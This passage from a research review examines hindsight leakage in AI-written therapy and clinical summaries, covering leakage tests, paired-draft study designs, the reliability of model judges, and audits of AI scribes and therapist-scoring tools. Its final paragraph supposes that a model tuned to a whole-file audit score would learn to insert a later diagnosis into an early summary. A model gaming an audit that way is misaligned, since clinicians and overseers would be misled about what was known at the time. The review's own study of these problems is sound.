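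TimeSPEC's effect on accuracy depended on how much hindsight helped with the task. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-35B, the score for ranking shares before the pandemic fell from 0.704 under the instruction alone to 0.613 under TimeSPEC. The score for predicting court rulings stayed about the same (0.815 and 0.818), and the score for estimating salaries rose from 0.635 to 0.695. Zhang and colleagues call the fall on shares a correction, because nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic. A repaired session summary would probably seem less perceptive too, because it would no longer draw on hindsight.

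A claim check can miss some leaks, as one of the share rankings shows. The model put five healthcare companies in the right order, with the vaccine maker Moderna first, but five of its nine claims leaked. The check without a search removed the three most explicit leaks, including one about the outbreak itself. It missed two vaguer ones, including one about a "vaccine development catalyst", and the ranking stayed almost perfect.

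Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much valid content the cycle removes, and such losses matter more in a summary than in a forecast. If the supervising model wrongly rejects a mention of the client's quarrel with her sister, the final summary will omit it. For a session summary, the rewriting step should also receive only the session 1 record, but a therapist who has that record ready can generate a new summary from it instead. The cycle is most useful for repairing a document whose other contents need to stay.

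### What a measured rate can establish

Suppose a clinic finds that its session 1 summaries mention the eventual diagnosis in 60% of cases. The therapists may be perceptive, or the summaries may contain hindsight, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove a similar result for forecasts. A model's score on past events mixes skill, leakage and legitimate knowledge of recent times. Without outside information, the model's leakage-free error could lie anywhere between the measured error and the worst possible one, and testing it on more questions doesn't narrow the range.

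The usual check for hindsight compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have leaked into training. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, the pattern auditors read as contamination.

They also argue that an average leakage rate is the wrong thing to measure. Their model assumes that leaked knowledge pulls a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth. If the honest forecast would have had a squared error of b₀, the leak removes

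b₀ × w(2 − w)

of that error. For example, an honest forecast of 20% for something that then happened has an error of 0.64. A leak that pulls it halfway to the truth makes it 60%, with an error of 0.16, so half the leak gives three quarters of the benefit. There is little to gain when the honest forecast was already close.

Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents also stated how events had turned out. At the highest dose of these statements, the copy that had seen the outcomes had an advantage of 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, although the formula overstated the effect on the hardest ones. A clinic that audits a random sample of its summaries may therefore find little hindsight, because most diagnoses are unsurprising. It should also sample cases with surprising diagnoses.

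If a supervisor checks 60 randomly chosen summaries and finds no claims based on information learned after the session, up to about 5% of the clinic's summaries could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes the checker never misses such a claim.

### What dating the claims misses

Checking claims one at a time can't catch errors in how they fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model split each summary into events, shuffle them and retell them as a smooth story in the new order. Every event in the retelling was true, but a consequence could now look like a cause. FactScore, which verifies facts separately, scored 50.5 at telling the originals from the retellings, where 50 is chance. The same model scored only 64.2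 when given the whole text, and that was the best result of any existing method. These were small models by today's standards, and newer ones may do better on whole texts, but a stronger model wouldn't help a method that doesn't check the order of events.

Selection is even harder to check because model judges seldom detect what a clinical note leaves out, as Fox and colleagues found. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from past summaries which sentences in the source notes clinicians tend to include, then flags important sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a model judge did, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. But if clinicians wrote the past summaries after the outcome was known, the system will learn what seems important in hindsight. It could then flag a missing remark about sleep but not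 the missing quarrel. A version for session summaries would have to learn from notes that therapists wrote on the day of the session.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact by replacing that fact in the source, leaving the summary unchanged, and measuring how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. A researcher could do the same with the psychiatrist's letter by changing "bipolar II disorder" to "insomnia". If the session 1 summary became much less probable, that would suggest the diagnosis had shaped it. Nobody has tried this. The method is also sensitive to wording and requires access to the model's probabilities.

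### A paired test

A simpler approach is to have the same model summarise session 1 twice, once with the later sessions in its context and once without, and see whether readers can tell the two summaries apart. This design draws on the secret-word experiments and on studies of hindsight in people. No published study appears to have used it with therapy summaries. The nearest clinical work is by Matsuura and colleagues, who reported shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

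The test needs more than two drafts per case:

| Draft | What the model receives besides session 1 | What the draft is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The clean version |
| A, second run | Nothing | Shows how much two clean drafts differ by chance |
| B | All later sessions | The version under test |
| C | Later sessions of the same length, with the revealing facts rewritten | Shows whether a longer file alone changes the draft |

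All four drafts use the same template and the same request for the view at session 1. Draft C follows the twin models of Zhang and Stadie, who removed the outcomes from one of two sets of documents matched on source, topic and length. The researchers should replace the revealing facts with ordinary ones, because a blank or a placeholder can itself point to the diagnosis. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* measures models' judgements after they have seen an outcome, both with and without an instruction to ignore it. A second version of draft B could add that instruction.

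Readers then do one of two tasks. Some see drafts A and B side by side, in random order, and say which one drew on later sessions. Others see a single draft and estimate the probability of each diagnosis on a fixed list. Readers must not know how the case ended. The second task shows whether draft B points towards the real diagnosis. The first can also catch a draft that avoids suggesting that diagnosis, for example by leaving out the sleep complaint, which would make readers less likely to suspect bipolar disorder.

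The cases need different final diagnoses, or readers could guess "bipolar" every time. Session 1 should also have left the diagnosis open, because later sessions can add little to a summary if the first already made it clear.

If later sessions let readers pick the right draft 65% of the time instead of 50%, the test needs about 85 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they pick it 60% of the time, the test needs about 194. These figures assume one judgement per case. Asking ten people about the same 20 cases gives 200 answers, but they come from only 20 independent files.

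The second task can use the same design as a study of supervisors. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) calculated that they needed 52 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Each participant read six cases, three with a good outcome and three with a bad one, and different participants saw the same case with different outcomes. Readers in the paired test would likewise see half their cases as draft A and half as draft B, and never the same case twice.

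A supervisor with a single disputed case can't run a study of this size, but could generate ten drafts with the later sessions included and ten without them. If nine of the first ten mentioned hypomania and none of the second ten did, the later sessions would clearly have caused the difference for that model and file. This would still not prove that the wording of an existing summary came from the later sessions, especially if a different model wrote it.

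### Language models as checkers

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model judged medical text or decisions. Thirteen of them reported simple agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Models did best on narrow questions with explicit criteria and worse on counselling, where one study found 73% agreement. On another set of counselling responses, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect.

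A weak checker can also score high on some measures of agreement. One judge in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed well with people on ordinary medical concepts (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement fell to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. That drop matters because an audit for hindsight consists largely of spotting small alterations. Other judges in the review confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones, a mistake very close to the one a checker of early sessions needs to catch.

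Models also have trouble with dates. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) finds basic limits in models' ability to order events. It recommends using models that reason at length and requiring them to justify that each fact was knowable by the date in question. For a therapy file, the model only has to find the entry that supports each fact, and a program can then compare the dates.

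The evidence on hindsight in wording comes from news articles. *BAIT* gave six models from 2026 ten annotated examples each and asked them to find articles that make an outcome seem to have been predictable. The models flagged 7.5 articles on average, while the human annotators identified 11. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only 1.7. The models tended to overuse categories with obvious verbal cues, such as negative words or a quoted expert, but hindsight has few such cues. Two trained annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained hindsight (0.63 on the same scale from chance to perfect), but the passages they marked overlapped less than for any other bias in the test. A reviewer may therefore be right that a summary contains hindsight but be unable to point to the sentence.

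A checker from the same model family as the writer may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same developer, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. If the writer treats "can't switch off" as a sign of hypomania, a related model may well accept that reading.

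Researchers disagree about whether AI judges also favour writing by related models in general. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges did so when compared with people and with unrelated judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect after subtracting human scores, and in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own work down. Favouritism matters less here than mistakes the judge shares with the model that wrote the summary, which even a harsh judge can make. Using a checker from another developer is an easy precaution, but both models may have learned to associate sleeplessness with hypomania from the same textbooks.

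A clinic can test its checker by taking summaries written from session 1 alone, altering half of them to reflect later information, and counting how many altered summaries the checker catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. Some of the alterations should be subtle, such as replacing "poor sleep" with "reduced need for sleep" or leaving out a quarrel mentioned in the session, because a checker that catches only the word "bipolar" adds little to a text search.

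### Reviewers who know the outcome

Human reviewers are also influenced by hindsight. Van Sassen and colleagues asked 62 supervisors, nearly all of them general practitioners, to grade trainees' reasoning in cases with two plausible diagnoses. The trainee never considered the second diagnosis, and the versions of each case differed only in the last paragraph, which gave the outcome. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the missed diagnosis harmed the patient. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so changing the outcome was enough to move the average grade from a pass to a fail.

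Grading again after writing feedback made no difference. The feedback would not have revealed the bias to someone else either, because about 97% of the comments were about the trainee's reasoning, not the result. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Zwaan and colleagues, in which doctors found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even though the steps leading to it were the same.

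These studies measured how people judge a clinician, but didn't test how well they spot hindsight in a document. Knowing the outcome could plausibly impair both, since a reviewer who has read the psychiatrist's letter may think "early signs of hypomania were evident" is fair. But a reviewer who hasn't read the later file can't tell whether an unsupported claim came from that file or was made up.

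The clinic can divide the work between two people. The first gets the summary and the session 1 record, but not the later file, and marks every claim that the record doesn't support. They also list anything important from the session that the summary leaves out, and write both lists down. The second reviewer then searches the whole file for the source of each marked claim and labels the claim late or invented, but doesn't overrule the first reviewer on what session 1 supported. In a small practice where everyone knows the case, the first reviewer will have to come from outside.

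## What studies of clinical notes and supervisory reports show

Researchers have checked AI-written notes from hospitals and clinics in some detail, and a few have tested systems that score therapists or write feedback for them. Nearly all of these studies compare a text with the one visit or session it describes. That comparison can show whether the text goes beyond the record, but not whether it uses information learned later. None of the studies had a model summarise an early therapy session with the later sessions in its context, so they don't measure how often later information leaks into therapy summaries. They are more useful for estimating how often drafts contain unsupported claims and how often clinicians catch them.

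### Visit notes and hospital summaries

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed error counts, though for a model that is now long out of date. The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to turn the doctor's note from each of 100 random visits to a San Francisco emergency department into a discharge summary. The prompt told the model to add nothing that was not in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors then checked each summary against the note. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors, while 42% contained invented content, 47% left out something relevant and 10% contradicted the note.

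Some of the inventions stemmed from the test material. Of the 48 that the reviewers classified, 15 filled in words that had been blacked out to protect privacy. One of these was the most dangerous error in the study, in which the model attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Another 11 were specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged. In two of the contradictions, GPT-4 gave an interim plan as the final one. Reviewers can evidently notice when a summary puts something at the wrong stage, although these two errors replaced a later plan with an earlier one, whereas hindsight adds later knowledge to an earlier account.

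Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report lower error rates from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

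The doctors rated drafts about their own visits without comparing them with a transcript, so they may have missed some errors. But they usually rated the drafts on the same day, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. They could not yet know how the case would turn out, which is an advantage over a reviewer who opens the file a year later.

Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an audit in which clinicians read 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical text and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If such errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

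In several recent studies, omissions were a bigger problem than inventions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared initial ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Doctors' records averaged 0.68 omissions, against 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for a DeepSeek model. Doctors and models invented things about equally often, roughly once in every four records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing or confusing information more often than invention. One invention they found changed a "moderate" heart valve problem to "severe". A similarly small change could make a session summary written with hindsight sound more certain than it should.

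Lin and colleagues, who built the omission detector described in the previous section, had two clinicians review its top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, but they often disagreed about which facts mattered. Of the 141 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed, both confirmed only 71.

An omission is only clearly an error if a competent person would have included the fact. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compared omissions in AI drafts with doctors' own notes. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, but when six doctors wrote up those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. This comparison would be valuable for therapy, because a fact missing from a session 1 summary can look like an obvious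 error after the diagnosis, even if most therapists would have left it out on the day. The audit also found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, which all but the least experienced of the six doctors removed.

Studies comparing the overall quality of AI and human notes have had mixed results. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes an April 2026 study that tested 11 AI scribes against 18 human note-takers on five recorded primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI scribes scored lower on every measure and, according to The Hospitalist, averaged 20.3 out of 50 on a case of back pain, compared with 43.8 for the human note-takers. But in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes on 18 real appointments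 scored slightly higher overall than the clinicians' own (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), though slightly lower on accuracy. Some of the difference may be because the second study compared AI notes with those from ordinary practice, which clinicians often write in a hurry.

### A reason without a test result

The error closest to hindsight in any of these audits appeared in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, in which clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. One AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". A rater checked the record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose well. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was getting worse.

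The summary had therefore attributed to the doctor a reason that depended on a result nobody had at the time. In the invented case, writing "The therapist suggested a sleep diary to monitor for hypomania" would be the same kind of error, and would make a sensible decision look better informed than it was.

The phrase doesn't prove hindsight, though, because doctors often raise a dose when a condition is getting worse, and the phrase could have come from the model's general knowledge. The rater called it a hallucination, which is the only label available for such an error when an audit has no category for timing. To find the cause, researchers would have to regenerate the summary from a record that stops at the decision and check whether the phrase still appears.

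The rater could also catch the error because the record gave the real reason. Therapists don't always write down why they chose an intervention. If the session 1 note said only "suggested sleep diary", the file would neither support nor contradict a false reason.

### AI notes in psychiatry and psychotherapy

There is far less evidence on mental health notes, and much of it concerns what clinicians think of the tools. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* describes a note-writing tool at Talkspace, an online therapy company. Nearly all of the company's full-time clinicians used it every week, which shows that it suits their work but doesn't establish that the notes are accurate. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, doctors and psychologists gave AI notes similar ratings overall, but psychologists were less happy with how concise they were. The researchers suggest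 that psychologists care more about social context and narrative detail, which short summaries can lose. In the invented case, such detail would include the quarrel with the sister and the trouble at work. The study's sample was small, so its findings are tentative.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked a patient about hearing voices. The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", which the clinician praised as a good translation into psychiatric language. The researchers were more cautious, because such phrasing may imply that a clinician explicitly assessed a symptom when they had asked about it differently or not at all.

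Auditors usually have to accept some translation of this kind. In their instructions for an AI checker, Fox and colleagues describe a made-up visit in which the doctor says that the heart sounds clear, and they count "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs" in the note as faithful. That seems reasonable for a routine examination. But a checker that accepts clinical terms for everyday words may also accept "reduced need for sleep" for "I just can't switch off", which changes the meaning. An audit of therapy notes would need a stricter rule for any phrase that is also a diagnostic criterion.

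Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, used a method that could be adapted to look for hindsight. They broke each report on six simulated interviews into yes-or-no items from a fixed list covering current complaints, social history, medication, preliminary diagnoses and more. They then compared the AI's reports with a reference answer and with reports by people. Each interview was separate, so the reports could not include knowledge from later sessions. To test for hindsight, researchers could base the reference answers on session 1 and give the model the whole treatment file. The item on preliminary diagnoses would then show whether the AI had mentioned bipolar disorder too early, and the items on social history would show whether it had left out the quarrel.

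### Scoring therapists from transcripts

A supervisory report judges the therapist, so its errors can harm the therapist's career as well as the client's care. Pillai and colleagues, whose comparison of evidence-first and score-first prompts is described earlier, built a system that scores therapy sessions and then writes feedback for the therapist.

The researchers used 420 real sessions, of which 318 came from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for people with schizophrenia and similar conditions, and 102 from a separate randomised trial. The scoring follows the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, which has ten categories, including setting an agenda, reviewing homework and asking questions that help the client examine a belief. Each category has six items. An item scores 1 if the therapist did it or had good reason not to, and 0 if they should have done it but didn't.

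Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the sessions, ten of them independently. On those ten, their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' preferred model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers. Its agreement with the supervisors was 0.46. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 30 sessions to choose the setup from 45 combinations of model, item grouping and reasoning method.

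The average also hides large differences between categories. Accuracy was 0.87 for social skills training, but only 0.53 to 0.55 for collaboration, asking for feedback and guided discovery, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Guided discovery includes using questions to consider alternative explanations, so the score would give a supervisor almost no help in judging whether the therapist should have explored other reasons for the poor sleep.

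Two further tests support using the scores to measure broad differences between sessions, though neither shows that a particular therapist's score is right. In the randomised trial, one therapist delivered both cognitive behavioural therapy and simple supportive contact. The model scored cognitive behavioural therapy higher on all five specific skills, and four of the differences were statistically clear. In the other trial, the manual called for social skills training in weeks 7 and 8, and the average score for that skill rose from 1.30 to about 3.22 out of 6 in those weeks.

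To write feedback, the system picks the three weakest of the five specific skills. A model then receives the 18 items for those skills, each with its score, supporting quotations and a short assessment, and writes one sentence of praise and one suggestion per skill. Adding passages from the treatment manual made no clear difference. Three mental health experts rated 30 samples highly, with an average of 4.62 out of 5 for how practical the suggestions were. They also rated clarity and whether they would be comfortable giving the feedback to a trainee, but they were not asked directly whether it was accurate.

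The feedback is only loosely tied to quoted evidence. In the scoring prompt, Pillai and colleagues instruct the model to copy one or two direct quotations before it gives a score, to leave the list empty if it finds none, and not to make any up. But they describe no program that checks whether the quotations occur in the transcript, and the finished feedback doesn't have to include any. Low scores also tend to concern things the therapist didn't do, for which there may be nothing to quote. The criticisms, which matter most to the therapist, may therefore have the least quoted support. Even the praise has to come from evidence about the three weakest skills, because the model that writes the feedback is given nothing else.

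The system scores each session using only that session's transcript, which keeps out later sessions but can't show how including them would change the scores. Hindsight would probably have the most effect on the rule about having good reason not to do something. After the bipolar diagnosis, a decision not to ask about periods of high energy looks much harder to justify. Researchers could score the same sessions again with the later transcripts added and count how many of the 60 items change.

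In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) kept out later information on a smaller scale. Their models rated empathy, self-disclosure and emotion in individual remarks from 1,610 sessions, using only earlier dialogue as added context. Agreement with trained student raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, and asking the model to cite specific cues made its scores more consistent. Adding the next few remarks would be an easy way to test whether a client's later tears lead the model to rate the therapist's earlier question as less empathetic.

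### A tool that shows its excerpts

In *CounselReflect*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that takes an uploaded counselling conversation and returns a summary of the session, scores for individual remarks, and supporting excerpts. Specialised classifiers score 12 measures, and a language model can score another 69 drawn from the counselling literature. The tool is mainly for people seeking support, but mental health professionals who tried it thought trainees could use it to review a session before meeting their supervisor.

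The excerpts make a score easier to challenge than feedback that gives only a conclusion, but they could well make people trust the score more than its accuracy justifies. The evidence that the reports are accurate is much weaker than the evidence for the fidelity system. Twenty users and six professionals tried the tool on synthetic conversations and rated their satisfaction and trust, with the professionals' trust averaging 5.0 out of 7. Nobody compared the reports with a supervisor's ratings of the same sessions. On separate test sets, the tool classified emotions correctly 58% of the time and support strategies 57% of the time. Both tasks involved choosing among several categories, so these rates are well above chance, but they are too low for a supervisor to rely on.

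### What the signing clinician answers for

*Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (September 2026), a report from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, gives some of the most specific professional advice on these tools. The Society is a division of the American Psychological Association (APA), but the report is guidance from a work group, not APA policy.

The work group recommends that psychologists review AI-written documentation before it enters the record, and that the software link each piece of information to its source in the chart or transcript. Supervisors should check treatment plans and the reasons for interventions in particular, because research suggests that AI scribes may overemphasise symptoms and say too little about what the clinician did. In the invented case, a scribe might describe the sleeplessness in full but leave out the sleep diary. The work group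 also suggests that training programmes consider keeping trainees off AI scribes until they can write adequate notes themselves. It wants supervisors to treat AI ratings as supplementary and never to decide on remediation or advancement from those ratings alone.

According to the Society, the APA's ethics code and its 2025 guidance on AI hold the psychologist fully accountable, however sophisticated the tool. A therapist who signs the session 1 summary is therefore as responsible for "early signs of hypomania were evident" as if they had written it themselves. The record-keeping rules in the first section also require late entries to be dated. US privacy law requires a formal agreement with any software company that handles identifiable patient information.

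All this depends on careful review, which is hard to sustain. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged, though some of those probably needed no changes. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises against treating AI text as a draft that needs only light editing. It cites a randomised trial in which doctors trained in the limits of AI still followed subtly wrong recommendations, and concludes that awareness of these limits alone is not enough. It mainly recommends that clinicians form their own view before they consult the AI.

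For a session summary, that remedy works only if the therapist forms an independent view on the day of the session. Any view of session 1 formed after session 4 will include the diagnosis. Two or three sentences written straight after each session would give the therapist something to compare with a later draft.

The links to sources would also need dates, as in the numbered-sentence design described earlier. Without dates, a link from the hypomania sentence to the psychiatrist's letter would make the sentence look well supported.

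### Grounding without timing

The table groups the studies by what they checked and gives the chance that each could have detected hindsight leakage.

| What the study checked | Studies | Could it have detected hindsight leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on a single visit or interview | Taylor and colleagues, HealthDay, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Gülegen and colleagues | No, because the AI had no later visits to draw on |
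| Summaries of a completed visit or hospital stay | Williams and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | Only if an event appeared at the wrong stage, because these summaries may use the outcome |
| Summaries of a longer record | *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | By chance, if a reader noticed a reason that preceded its evidence |
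| Initial ward-round records | *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* | Not as a separate error, because it counted only inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications |
| Scores for a session or remark | Pillai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | No, because the design kept later material out |
| Opinions and use of a tool | *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Li and colleagues | No, because ratings and interviews don't date claims |

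One of these audits would not be enough for early therapy sessions, because its result would depend on which record the auditor used. Suppose a summary of session 1 makes 20 claims, 18 supported by the session 1 record and two supported only by records of later sessions. An auditor who checks the summary against the whole file will find no errors, while one who checks it against the session 1 record alone will find two unsupported claims and probably call them inventions. Checking against both records, as the two reviewers in the previous section do, would show that the two claims rely on information from later sessions.

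Auditing against the whole file can also make a faithful early summary look worse. "Poor sleep, cause unclear" was accurate after session 1, but an auditor who had the psychiatrist's letter could mark it as inaccurate or as omitting early hypomania. If a developer then adjusted the model to improve its audit score, the model would learn to put the later diagnosis into the early summary.
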